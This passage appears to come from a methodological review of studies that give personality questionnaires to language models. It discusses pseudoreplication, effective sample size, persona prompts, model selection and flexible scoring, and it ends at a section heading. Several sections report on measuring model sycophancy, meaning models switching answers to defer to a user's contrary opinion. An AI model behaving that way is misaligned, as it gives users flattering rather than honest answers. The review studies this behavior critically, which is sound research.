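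The second profile was based on a collection of 104 real messages rather than on questions to the model about itself. The messages included questions to chatbots and letters to an advice column, and each came with five prepared replies. When the collection was built, 681 people rated how close the replies were to their own thinking and filled in the short questionnaires. A reply counted as agreeable if its ratings correlated with the raters' agreeableness at .30 or more.

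Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to produce each prepared reply. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The score for a trait c is

score(c) = (1/|S|) Σₛ [ (1/|Rₛ|) Σᵣ log P(r | s) ]

where S is the set of messages with at least one reply that counts toward the trait, and Rₛ is the set of such replies to message s. The formula averages the replies to each message first and then averages across messages, so that a message with several agreeable replies does not count more than others.

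The two methods ranked a model's traits quite differently. The table shows the rank correlations, averaged over the eight models.

| Profiles compared | Big Five | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .77 | .74 |
| Probabilities and long questionnaire | .26 | .31 |
| Probabilities and short questionnaire | .11 | .28 |

For individual models, the correlation between the probability profile and the long Big Five questionnaire ranged from −.50 to .90. Each correlation is based on a ranking of only five traits, so it is weak evidence on its own. The average gap is better evidence, and it was statistically significant for both traits and values.

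Each additional token lowers a reply's total probability, so long replies get lower scores regardless of content. When Song and colleagues used the average per token instead, the correlations for values fell from .31 to −.04 and from .28 to −.16, while those for the Big Five were .17 and .14. The two methods still disagreed, but depending on the scoring rule, a researcher could report either a weak positive relationship for values or none.

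Song and colleagues think models give consistent ratings partly because they can tell what an item measures. On the long Big Five questionnaire, the trait that an item belonged to explained 49 percent of the variation in ratings, against 9 percent expected by chance. It explained no more of the variation in the probabilities than expected by chance. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to be less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation in ratings explained by the trait fell to 24 percent. Ratings of the rewritten items also agreed better with the probability profiles, which supports their explanation over the possibility that the rewritten items simply measure the traits less well.

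The methods also gave different results when models played people of a certain age, sex, education or political leaning. The models' questionnaire answers mostly shifted in the same direction as the differences between real groups in a European survey, but their probabilities showed no such pattern. In studies that use characters to get more observations, a character may therefore change a model's self-description without changing its replies in the same way.

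In people, questionnaire scores predicted which of the prepared replies they found closest to their own thinking, even among participants whose data had not been used to label the replies. This is evidence against the objection that the replies have little to do with what questionnaires measure. A stronger objection is that a model might never write any of the five replies itself. The study also compares traits within each model, and its probability scores are not comparable between models. It gives good reason to doubt that a questionnaire accurately describes an individual model, but it does not test whether models that score higher on agreeableness behave more agreeably than those that score lower.

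### Keeping the version that works

Small changes in trait scores can create a false link to behavior. In an invented example, a researcher uses two prompts to measure the agreeableness of five models.

| Model | Sycophancy rate | Agreeableness, first prompt | Agreeableness, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .10 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| B | .20 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| C | .30 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| D | .40 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
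| E | .50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy is exactly zero with the first prompt and .94 (p = .015) with the second, although only two scores have changed, by 0.2 and 0.1 points. If the researcher keeps the second prompt because it gives a significant correlation, they will report a nearly perfect link.

This need not involve dishonesty. The researcher might switch prompts because the first led to more refusals. That is a good reason, but they might never have looked for it if the first prompt had produced a link between trait scores and behavior.

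The choices also multiply. Three instructions, two answer orders, two ways of presenting the items, two rules for missing answers and two scoring methods give 48 versions of one trait score, before the researcher has chosen among criterion tasks. The more closely these versions agree across models, the less the choice among them can change the result. If a paper reports the correlations between versions, readers can judge how much that choice could have mattered.

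### Choosing a prompt without looking at the scores

Fedorinina and colleagues tried several prompts before the main experiment and kept the one with the fewest refusals and the most answers in the right format. They report that they did not look at what the models answered when they chose it. If so, they could not have favored a prompt for the trait profiles it produced.

Readers can check only part of the prompt selection. The paper gives the selection rule and the full text of the chosen prompt, and it lists the missing answers for each model. It does not give the rejected prompts, how many there were, or how often models refused them. With that information, readers could rerun all the candidates and check whether the chosen prompt wins under the stated rule, as long as the same models are available.

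Readers cannot check from the paper whether the researchers looked at the scores. The researchers had to collect the answers to count the valid ones, and they could have calculated trait scores from those answers in moments. A dated record of the candidates and the rule, made before they queried any model, would at least show that they had not come up with the rule afterwards. The temptation was smaller than in many studies, because they did not test whether the scores predicted behavior on a separate task.

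Even an honest, blind choice of prompt favors certain scores. A rule that minimizes refusals will tend to pick prompts that discourage a model from answering as an AI. The prompt Fedorinina and colleagues chose begins by telling the model that it is a human taking a psychological questionnaire, whereas Shao and colleagues told models to answer as themselves and not to role-play. Fedorinina and colleagues found high neuroticism in almost all their models, while Shao and colleagues found fairly high emotional stability, its opposite, in most of theirs. Both studies included GPT-5.4, but they differed in language, questionnaires and most of the models, so the prompt may explain only part of the contradiction.

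## Who counts as a respondent, and which models are included?

Each respondent supplies one trait score and one behavioral outcome. In research on people, each pair comes from a different person. With language models, a researcher can test many models, run one model many times under varied settings, or have one model play many characters, often called personas. This choice determines the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one observation, and changes what the correlation between trait scores and behavior measures.

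| Unit of analysis | What differs between observations | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Training | Do models that describe themselves as more agreeable give way to users more often? |
| A run of one model | Temperature, system prompt and chance | When one model's agreeableness score rises from one run to another, does it also give way more often? |
| A model playing one persona | The description of the character | When a description raises a model's agreeableness score, does it also make the model give way more often? |

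The correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy can be positive across models but negative within each one. Suppose model A averages 3.7 on agreeableness and gives way on 10 percent of dilemmas, while model B averages 4.1 and gives way on 30 percent. Model B is both more agreeable and more sycophantic. Within each model, though, the runs with slightly higher agreeableness scores could be those in which it gives way slightly less. If a researcher pools all the runs, the gap between the two models will outweigh these small differences, and the correlation will be strongly positive.

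Averages over models can also mislead. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated correlations within each of 11 models, using about 54 runs per correlation, and then pooled them. For questions about specific intentions and related attitudes, the pooled correlation was .25 (confidence interval .22 to .28), but the correlations for individual models ranged from −.53 to .75. The narrow interval describes the average of these 11 models and does little to predict the correlation in a twelfth.

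### Many runs, few models

Repeated runs are easy to collect, and researchers may mistakenly count them as separate respondents. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 answers from one model and analyzes them as 1,000 independent participants. If each answer comes from a fresh conversation, the answers can show quite precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but not how models differ from one another. Lin calls this error pseudoreplication, a term from biology for treating repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many.

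The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much information such data lose. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values that they gave to 20 models, use his formula to explain why repeated answers should not count separately. If each model supplies m observations and there are N observations in total, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between models. It is 0 if runs of the same model are no more alike than runs of different models, in which case every run counts as a separate observation, and 1 if all runs of a model are identical, in which case only the number of models counts. Kish's formula is for an average; for a correlation between two measures, ρ is replaced by approximately the product of their intraclass correlations.

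Suppose a researcher runs 12 models 27 times each, which gives 324 pairs of trait and behavior scores. The intraclass correlation is .9 for the trait score and .8 for the behavior, and their product is .72. The effective sample size is then 324 / (1 + .72 × 26), or about 16. A correlation is significant beyond about .11 with 324 independent pairs, but it has to be beyond about .50 with 16. If no link exists and the researcher uses the lower threshold, chance will produce a significant correlation in roughly two out of three studies.

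Lin notes that standard errors calculated as if the answers were independent can be too small by a factor of three or more. In this example the factor is about 4.4.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs, so that each model contributes one pair and the sample size is 12. A researcher can also keep all the runs and use a statistical method that allows for their dependence, such as multilevel modeling, which is common. Lin recommends using at least 20 models for multilevel modeling and treating results from fewer than five as a description of those models only. Even with a correction for dependence, tests on 11 to 20 models that should give 5 percent false positives can give 8 to 12 percent, according to Didenko and colleagues.

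### Models from the same developer

Even with one pair per model, the pairs may not be independent. A developer often reuses training data, methods and human raters from one model to the next. If one company trains all its models to be warm and deferential, they may all have high agreeableness scores and high sycophancy rates. Counting four such models as four independent data points would overstate the evidence for a link between the two, because all four results would reflect the same training decision.

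Kish's formula also applies when the clusters are developers instead of models. If 12 models come from three developers, four from each, and the product of the two intraclass correlations is .5, the effective sample size is 12 / (1 + .5 × 3), or about 5.

Good evidence shows that models resemble one another, although most of it does not concern traits. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructed a family tree of models from how they function, without using release dates, and the tree generally recovered real lines of descent, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others,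 which would produce agreement even among students, but agreement was also about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So the models in a sample with one leading model from each developer are not fully independent either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at .74 to .82. These correlations probably exaggerate the models' similarity, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

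Models from the same developer resemble each other much less on other measures. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how strongly they changed each model's output when added to a prompt. The rankings of two OpenAI models correlated at .44, while correlations between different families were close to zero. In the intention study by Kocielnik and colleagues, the models with the highest and lowest correlations, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both came from Anthropic. The reduction in effective sample size from a shared developer therefore depends on the measure, and researchers can estimate it only by testing several models from each of several developers. A simple check is to leave out one developer at a time and see whether the link between trait scores and behavior remains.

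### Personas as respondents

The best-known positive result uses personas to get around the shortage of models. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues studied 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

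The researchers started with 50 short biographies, which mention things like a favorite food or a parent's job. They combined each biography with five item instructions and five ways of presenting the answer options, making 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent took a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory and 11 questionnaires on related subjects such as aggression and creativity. The researchers presented every item separately and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

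The scores were much more coherent in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, which have learned only to continue text. Scores on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at an average of .90 for GPT-4o and the largest instruction-trained PaLM model, but at about zero for the three Llama 2 base models. Among instruction-trained models, larger ones generally did better.

Agreement between questionnaires is weak evidence about behavior. For example, an instruction that makes a model more inclined to agree with statements can shift its scores on several questionnaires at once. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized this limitation, so they added a criterion task in which the model wrote social media posts.

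For this they wrote 2,250 new prompts. Each combined one of 50 biographies with adjectives that set one of the Big Five traits at one of nine levels, such as extremely cooperative or a bit uncooperative. To save computation, they used only the most capable model in each of four families: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text, then rated the posts.

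The trait scores correlated with the ratings of the posts at an average of .67, which Serapio-García and colleagues compare with .38 in an earlier study of people. The prompted level also correlated with the posts, at an average of .68 to .82 depending on the model. The weakest result was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM.

These correlations are too large to be due to chance. The 2,250 prompts can't be counted as 2,250 separate people, but a correlation of .67 would be significant even with 45 independent observations, one for each combination of trait and level. The meaning of the correlations is less clear because the same description shaped both the questionnaire answers and the behavior, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues.

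The instruction alone could produce a correlation of about the reported size, without any further disposition in the model. In 11 of the 12 models that received such prompts, the prompted level correlated with the questionnaire score at an average of .80 or more. As a rough calculation, suppose that correlation is .90, the level correlates with the posts at .75, and nothing else connects the scores to the posts. The scores and the posts will then correlate at .90 × .75, or about .68, which is almost exactly the reported figure. The comparison is loose because the reported average covers all 2,250 prompts, four-fifths of which targeted some other trait.

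A researcher could compare only prompts that target the same trait at the same level, so that the remaining differences would come from the biographies and from chance. If the characters with higher scores still wrote more agreeable posts, the questionnaire would be detecting something that the adjectives had not determined.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models were prompted to show levels of each trait from extremely low to extremely high, while the human participants received no such instructions. A wider range of scores tends to raise a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same.

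The study supports the conclusion that a company that gives a chatbot a personality through its prompt can use a questionnaire to check whether the prompt has worked, and can expect the same personality to appear in the chatbot's writing. In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a statement from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García said that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts behavior in the real world. The posts support this for writing style in four models that are now old, when the prompt specifies the personality. They do not show that, without such a prompt, a model with a higher score will behave differently from one with a lower score. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that characters simulated on one model are not independent, and that results from them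 apply only to that model with the same settings and similar prompts.

### Twelve models without assigned characters

Han and colleagues studied 12 instruction-tuned models without assigning them a personality, and reached a largely negative conclusion. The six small models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the six large ones were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Eight of the 12 belonged to the Llama and Qwen families.

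Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, which gave six trait scores. Besides the moral dilemmas for sycophancy, the models faced four other tests:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would cost points and end the game.
- **Stereotyping:** it matched words such as "peace" and "violence" to social groups.
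- **Overconfidence:** it answered factual questions and stated its confidence, which the researchers compared with its accuracy.
- **Consistency:** it saw its own answer again and restated its confidence.

The observations for both the questionnaires and the tasks came from 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and repetition. For each model and task, Han and colleagues estimated whether the trait scores predicted the outcome, then checked whether the direction of the relationship matched what they expected from studies of people.

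About 24 percent of the associations were significant, and 52 percent of those were in the same direction as in humans. Twelve models, six traits and five tasks allow up to 360 associations, so roughly 86 were significant. If no links existed and the tests worked as intended, about 18 would have been significant. The models may therefore have real links whose direction differs from model to model. But the p values may also be too small. At a low temperature, three repetitions with the same prompt can be nearly identical, in which case the 27 runs carry little more information than one run for each of the nine combinations of prompt and temperature.

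The direction of the associations is easier to interpret. The 52 percent share that matched the human pattern is about what chance would give. But with about 86 associations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 41 to 63 percent even if they are independent, so a slight tendency toward the human pattern remains possible.

A more serious objection to reading this as evidence that agreeable models are no more sycophantic than others is that the analysis could miss stable differences between models. It tests whether changes in a model's score from run to run accompany changes in that model's behavior. The three system prompts, such as "Respond to instructions", are unlikely to change a model's personality much, and Han and colleagues also adjusted for average differences between prompts and between temperatures. Much of the remaining variation was probably chance, and chance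 variation in a questionnaire cannot predict chance variation in a separate conversation.

Han and colleagues did make larger changes in a second experiment, where they gave the models either an agreeable persona or one with strong self-regulation. They wrote each persona in three ways and tested whether they could tell from the trait scores, or from the behavior, that a model had received it. For one version of the agreeable persona, the regression coefficient was 3.95 for agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. This means that a rise of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03.

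The other versions gave similar results for the trait scores. The coefficients for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one was significant, so the persona may have had a small effect on this behavior. The self-regulation persona had no detectable effect on risk-taking in any version.

In contrast, Serapio-García and colleagues' prompts changed the posts, and Shah and colleagues' detailed characters changed how often Llama 3.1 8B agreed with opinions. A model can express a character in the words of a post or an opinion, but has very little room to do so in a yes-or-no answer or a number of cards.

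A later experiment suggests that prompting alone does not explain the gap between self-reports and behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, applying the same change during questionnaires and risk-taking tasks. Changes derived from descriptions of personality clearly shifted self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behavior in none of 40. Changes derived from the model's own choices in a task shifted behavior in all 16 tests, but self-reports only weakly. This is strong evidence of a gap for risk-taking, but only in small models.

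### Choosing the models after seeing the results

The per-model results in the study by Han and colleagues show how much can depend on which models a researcher includes. Human studies gave a clear direction for 28 of the 30 trait-task pairs. For most models, about half of those 28 associations ran in the same direction as in humans, counting both significant and nonsignificant ones. The smaller Llama and Qwen models, for example, matched the human direction on 43 to 50 percent of the pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched on 64 percent, GPT-4o on 68 percent and Qwen3 235B on 82 percent (23 of 28). Only the interval for Qwen3 235B excluded 50 percent.

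A researcher who included only those three models could have reported that 71 percent of associations in leading models ran in the human direction. If all 84 associations were independent, chance would produce a share that high less than once in 1,000 studies. The researcher could have justified the choice by saying that small models are too weak to have a coherent personality. The researcher could also have called these the largest models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of theirs. But a rule based on known size would have had to include Llama 3.1 405B, which has more parameters than Qwen3 235B.

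The link between agreeableness and sycophancy depends on the selection even more. Han and colleagues report these coefficients:

| Models analyzed | Coefficient for agreeableness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.91 | Not significant |
| Six small | −10.46 | p < .01 |
| Six large | 6.61 | p < .01 |
| Four Llama | −2.90 | Not significant |
| Four Qwen | −1.80 | Not significant |

Depending on which models they include, researchers could use the same data to report that agreeable models are more sycophantic, that they are less sycophantic, or that there is no link. Each choice of sample could seem reasonable. For example, researchers might choose large models because people use them most, or small ones because anyone can rerun them. The p values also deserve caution, because the paper describes adjustments for temperature and system prompt but mentions none for differences between models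 in these pooled analyses. If there was none, the analyses treat six models as 162 independent observations.

Readers can see the problem only because Han and colleagues reported all 12 models and every group in the table and described Qwen3 235B as an exception.

The exception is hard to judge. If the 28 directions were independent coin flips, a model would match on 23 or more about once in 2,200 tries, and at least one of 12 models would do that well in about one in 180 studies. But a model's trait scores tend to rise and fall together, so one pattern can count several times. In the Qwen models, for instance, all six traits predicted consistency in the expected direction. If the 28 directions carried only as much information as 10 coin flips, at least one of 12 models would reach 80 percent in about half of all studies. Kocielnik and colleagues later retested Qwen3 235B, and its Big Five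 scores predicted almost nothing.

It is still possible that traits carry over into behavior only in larger models. Serapio-García and colleagues had already found more coherent scores in larger models, so the idea does not depend on Han and colleagues' results. To test it, a researcher would have to compare large and small models directly, using models other than the ones that suggested it.

A researcher with 12 models can form 2,510 different groups of six or more. Most would look arbitrary, but groups based on size, developer, release date or public availability would not. The researcher can remove this freedom to choose by writing down a rule before testing, such as including every model above a certain size that a named service offers on a given date, or by registering models that have not yet been released. The rule should also say what happens to models that refuse too many questions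 or always behave the same way.

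## Which behavior counts as the test of a trait?

After deciding which models to include, researchers still choose which behavior the trait score should predict and how to measure that behavior. Either choice can create or remove a link between trait and behavior, even if the questionnaire answers stay the same. Psychologists who study aggression have argued about this freedom for years because their most popular laboratory task can be scored in many ways.

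### One aggression task, many scores

In the competitive reaction time task, a participant plays a game of speed against an unseen opponent, and the winner of each round punishes the loser. The opponent isn't real, and the computer normally decides in advance who wins. The punishment was an electric shock in 1967, but now it is usually a blast of noise. The participant sets the volume and often the length of the blast, and researchers treat louder and longer blasts as more aggressive.

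A typical game has 25 rounds, so researchers must reduce many settings to one score. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found at least 13 ways of doing this. Some researchers used only the first round, because players have not yet been provoked. Others averaged the volume over all rounds, multiplied volume by the length of the blast or the logarithm of that length, or counted the rounds at the three loudest settings. Bartholow and Sestir changed methods between papers. They multiplied average volume by average length in 2005, then standardized the two and added them in 2006.

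Elson and colleagues applied the scores to three of their own experiments. In one, 84 people played a shooting game with either gory deaths or a gun that fired tennis balls, and the conclusion depended on which score they used.

| Score | Apparent effect of the violent game | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average volume | None | .074 |
| Volume in the first round | None | .779 |
| Number of rounds at volume 8 to 10 | More aggression | < .001 |
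| Number of rounds at volume 1 to 3 | Less aggression | .002 |

Players of the violent game chose both very loud and very quiet blasts more often, which largely canceled out in the average. Elson and colleagues added the count of quiet blasts, which was not one of the 13 published scores, to find out why more loud blasts had not raised the average. In their largest experiment, with 214 participants, none of the 13 scores showed a significant effect, though the p values ranged from .070 to .934.

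By 2019 the count had risen to more than 150 scoring methods, according to a review cited in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (Hyatt, Chester and colleagues, 2019). That paper examined the link between aggression scores and personality traits, and concluded that it varied only "slightly" with the scoring method. Having many ways to score a behavior therefore does not always lead to many different conclusions.

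*The competitive reaction time task* (2019) presents the flexibility as useful because it lets researchers test a wide range of hypotheses. That is a good reason to have several scores, since unprovoked aggression and retaliation may well need different ones, but a researcher can still choose between them after seeing the results each one gives. Hyatt, in *A Morally Driven Case for Increasing Methodological Rigor in Aggression Science*, accepts that the variety can be a strength and recommends preregistration and public code to answer suspicions of p-hacking.

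### Scoring how often a model gives way

Sycophancy tests for language models leave similar choices. Kocielnik and colleagues used the same kind of test as Han and colleagues, with 52 moral dilemmas, and counted how often a model switched to the user's answer. That is a sensible rule, but a researcher could defend several others:

- Subtract the switches that occur when the question is repeated without any remark, because models sometimes change their answers by chance.
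- Leave out dilemmas that the model declines to answer after hearing the user's opinion.
- Use only dilemmas on which the model gave the same first answer several times, so that it had a settled answer to abandon.
- Average the switches to "yes" and the switches to "no" separately, because a model may tend to say yes to anything.
- Measure how much the remark raises the probability of the user's answer, even if the model does not switch.
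- Keep disagreeing, and count how many remarks it takes before the model gives way.

In an invented example, three models each answer 100 dilemmas. Model A switches its answer on 30 dilemmas after the user's remark and on 25 when the question is only repeated. Model B switches on 20 after the remark and 2 after the repetition. Model C switches on 18 after the remark and 2 after the repetition, but it also declines to answer 50 dilemmas after the remark.

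| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches as a share of all dilemmas | .30 | .20 | .18 |
| The same, minus switches on plain repetition | .05 | .18 | .16 |
| Switches as a share of dilemmas answered | .30 | .20 | .36 |

Each model is the most sycophantic under one of the rules. A researcher who already knows the trait scores could pick the rule that ranks the most agreeable model as the most sycophantic, and could give a good reason for the choice.

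The choice of test questions also affects whether a switched answer shows sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues describe sycophancy as conforming to users at the expense of accuracy, but a moral dilemma has no agreed correct answer, so a switch might reflect reasonable doubt. With factual questions, a researcher could count only switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. If the model replies at length, the researcher must also decide whether people or an LLM judge should rate the replies.

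### Four tasks and two questionnaires

In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues published an experiment that shows how such decisions can change a result. They suspected that earlier studies had found weak links between trait scores and behavior partly because the Big Five are too broad to predict a specific act. So they compared the Big Five Inventory with a questionnaire based on Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior.

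According to this theory, behavior follows from intention, and intention depends on attitude (whether the person thinks the act is a good idea), subjective norm (the feeling that others expect it) and perceived behavioral control (the belief that one can do it). The questionnaire had four items on attitude and three each on norm, control and intention. Each item named a particular task and a policy for handling it, such as following a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds of a card game.

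| Task | What the model did | The two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, in 20 rounds | Avoid losses, or seek gains |
| Sycophancy | Answered 52 dilemmas with and without a user's contrary opinion | Judge independently, or defer when uncertain |
| Honesty | Stated its confidence in 30 factual answers, then restated it | Report calibrated confidence, or keep confidence stable |
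| Implicit bias | Sorted words between social groups in six areas | Sort without bias, or sort quickly and intuitively |

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models from eight developers, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, all now behind the best available. They ran each model at the same 27 settings as Han and colleagues. With two policies, this gave about 54 observations for each combination of model, task and questionnaire scale.

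The study scored behavior by how closely it followed the policy named in the questionnaire. For example, a model that never gave way to the user got the highest possible score for a policy of independent judgment and the lowest for a policy of deferring. The study then calculated a correlation within each model and pooled the results.

Models completed the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation, where they could see their earlier answers, or in two separate ones. Kocielnik and colleagues regarded the shared conversation as the best case for finding a link between trait scores and behavior. If none appeared there, there would be little point in looking for one under harder conditions.

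| Task | Scale | Shared conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

The Big Five did far worse. In the shared conversation, the better of the two traits for each task reached only .06 or .07 on honesty, sycophancy and the card game. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behavior, three were significant, and only one of those had the expected sign. Kocielnik and colleagues concluded that questionnaires can predict models' behavior, but only with specific questions and only for some tasks.

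### A negative correlation that counts as a success

In the shared conversation, the pooled correlation for the planned-behavior questionnaire was .25 when the implicit-bias task was included and .40 when it was excluded. Kocielnik and colleagues report both figures but emphasize .40, which they place within the range of correlations between intentions and behavior in humans.

The researchers treated the bias task separately because the theory of planned behavior is about deliberate acts, while this task is meant to detect associations outside deliberate control. A model with a stronger stated intention to sort without bias showed more bias, which they consider consistent with theory. They note that people who strongly want to suppress bias sometimes show more of it. Developers also train models to express opposition to bias, which might change the models' statements more than their associations.

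But the theory could also have accommodated other results. The appendix calls the task a negative control, meaning that the usual link between intention and behavior should be absent, but it also describes an expected negative correlation. In people, the correlation between stated and implicit attitudes is usually weakly positive, at .15 to .25, and only occasionally negative. A correlation near zero would therefore have fitted the negative control, a negative one would have fitted the expected correlation, and a weakly positive one would have resembled the usual human result.

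The decision also affects the number of successes. Kocielnik and colleagues counted 41 of 77 correlations (53 percent) as both significant and in the expected direction, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance. Eight of the 41 are negative correlations on the bias task. If those eight are not counted as successes, the share falls to 43 percent, still far above chance. On the other tasks, nine correlations were significant in the wrong direction, also well above chance, so the models differed from one another in ways the theory did not predict.

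The same negative correlation raises the count of successes but lowers the pooled average. Someone who considered it a success could reverse its sign before pooling, which would raise the average to about .43. The choice of scales also changes the average. Kocielnik and colleagues assigned each task one scale as its main predictor and also tested intention on every task. The top row of the table gives their two pooled results, and the other numbers are rough calculations from their task averages.

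| Scales included | Bias task included | Bias task left out | Bias task included with sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those tested | .25 | .40 | .43 |
| Only the assigned scale | .12 | .36 | .43 |
| Only intention | .17 | .43 | .47 |

All nine numbers come from the same answers and the same behavior. A reader who saw only .12 would think the questionnaire nearly useless, but .47 equals the benchmark Kocielnik and colleagues use, the human average for intentions.

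### Which scale belongs to which task

Kocielnik and colleagues assigned the perceived control scale to the card game, subjective norm to sycophancy, attitude to honesty and intention to implicit bias. The assigned scales correlated with behavior at only .14 for the card game and .19 for sycophancy. The better-known figures of .22 and .47 are the correlations for intention. Reporting intention is reasonable because the theory treats it as the closest cause of behavior, but then the assigned scale is not really the main test.

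The assignment of scales to tasks is inconsistent. The appendix's task list links the card game to perceived control and the honesty task to attitude, but the accompanying text reverses the two. This matters a lot for the card game, because attitude correlated with behavior at just .02. On the bias task, the correlation with behavior was −.74 for attitude and .08 for perceived control. Choosing one of four scales for each of four tasks allows 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments, and a researcher could probably argue for many of them.

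To compare the questionnaires, Kocielnik and colleagues used the scale from each that had the largest correlation on each task, so that each was judged by its best result. When neither link is real, choosing the larger of two pooled correlations adds only about .02 to .04 on average here, so chance selection cannot explain the large gap on honesty. But if they had used only the assigned scale for planned behavior, its advantage over the best Big Five trait would have shrunk from .40 to .13 on sycophancy and from .16 to .08 on the card game, while staying at about .60 on honesty.

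The comparison also favors specific questions by design. Kocielnik and colleagues scored behavior against the named policy for the planned-behavior questionnaire, but used the plain outcome for the Big Five on most tasks, because a general trait does not specify a policy. They acknowledge this difference and say they wanted to test specificity.

The changes in a model's Big Five scores across the 27 settings were also barely repeatable. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave the same questionnaire again at the same setting in the other kind of conversation, the two scores correlated at only .01 to .10, depending on the trait. They argue that unreliable measurement does not explain the Big Five's failure, because the items for each trait agreed well with one another, especially when models played characters. But agreement among items does not make the changes from setting to setting repeatable.

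The correlation for agreeableness was .07. Under the formula for random error in the section on free choices, a true correlation of .20 would then appear as about .05, even if the behavior were measured perfectly. The observed correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was .06, with a confidence interval from −.09 to .21. The data therefore do not show that the link is weaker in models than in people.

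Kocielnik and colleagues also had the models play 30 characters, which made openness scores much more repeatable (.61 instead of .01). Within a shared conversation, the correlation between openness and risk-taking in the card game rose from .06 to .21, an increase they call suggestive. Correlations for the best traits on the other tasks stayed between −.08 and .09. One positive result out of four is weak evidence, but it appeared where the trait score had become more reliable.

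All these correlations concern changes within a model. Comparisons between models gave different results, though only 11 models were available. Models with higher neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected (a standardized coefficient of .63, p = .003). Models with higher openness showed more bias, the opposite of what Kocielnik and colleagues expected. More agreeable models were, if anything, slightly less sycophantic, but the confidence interval, from −.92 to .38, includes both a strong negative relationship and a moderate positive one.

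### Fifty-four observations in two groups

On three of the four tasks, the 54 observations for each model form two separate groups, one for each policy. Suppose a model rates independent judgment at about 6 and deferring at about 4, whatever the temperature or system prompt. It also follows the policy of independence almost perfectly and the policy of deferring less than half the time. The 54 points then form two tight groups, and the correlation between ratings and behavior is close to 1, even if higher ratings within each group have no connection with behavior.

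In the extreme case, the data contain little more information than two points would. A straight line always fits two points perfectly, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1, and its sign depends on a single comparison. This may help explain why the correlations for attitude and honesty ranged from −.73 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to .97 in Claude 4.5 Haiku.

In one of several checks, Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the raw data and allowed for dependence among observations from the same model. The estimates kept the same signs but became less certain. For intention and sycophancy, the confidence interval widened from .39–.53 in the main analysis to .09–.98.

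In another check, they subtracted one policy's rating from the other's at each setting, and did the same with the behavior. This removes a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. They then tested whether larger differences in ratings accompanied larger differences in behavior, using 297 pairs of observations. For the card game, the correlation rose from .22 to .46. The evidence for a link within the shared conversation is strongest for this task, because it is the only one where ratings and behavior also varied together within each policy. However, the main analysis gave it the lowest positive correlation.

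The sycophancy correlation fell from .47 to −.02, and the bias correlation changed from −.59 to .16. The honesty correlation changed from .67 to −.37, but Kocielnik and colleagues advise against interpreting that number. Calibrated confidence and stable confidence are not opposites, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning.

It is unclear whether this check was meant to be the main analysis. Kocielnik and colleagues call the difference between policies the primary predictor in their list of tasks but treat it as a robustness check in their statistical appendix. If it had been the main analysis, the paper would have reported no link between intention and sycophancy even in a shared conversation.

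### One conversation or two

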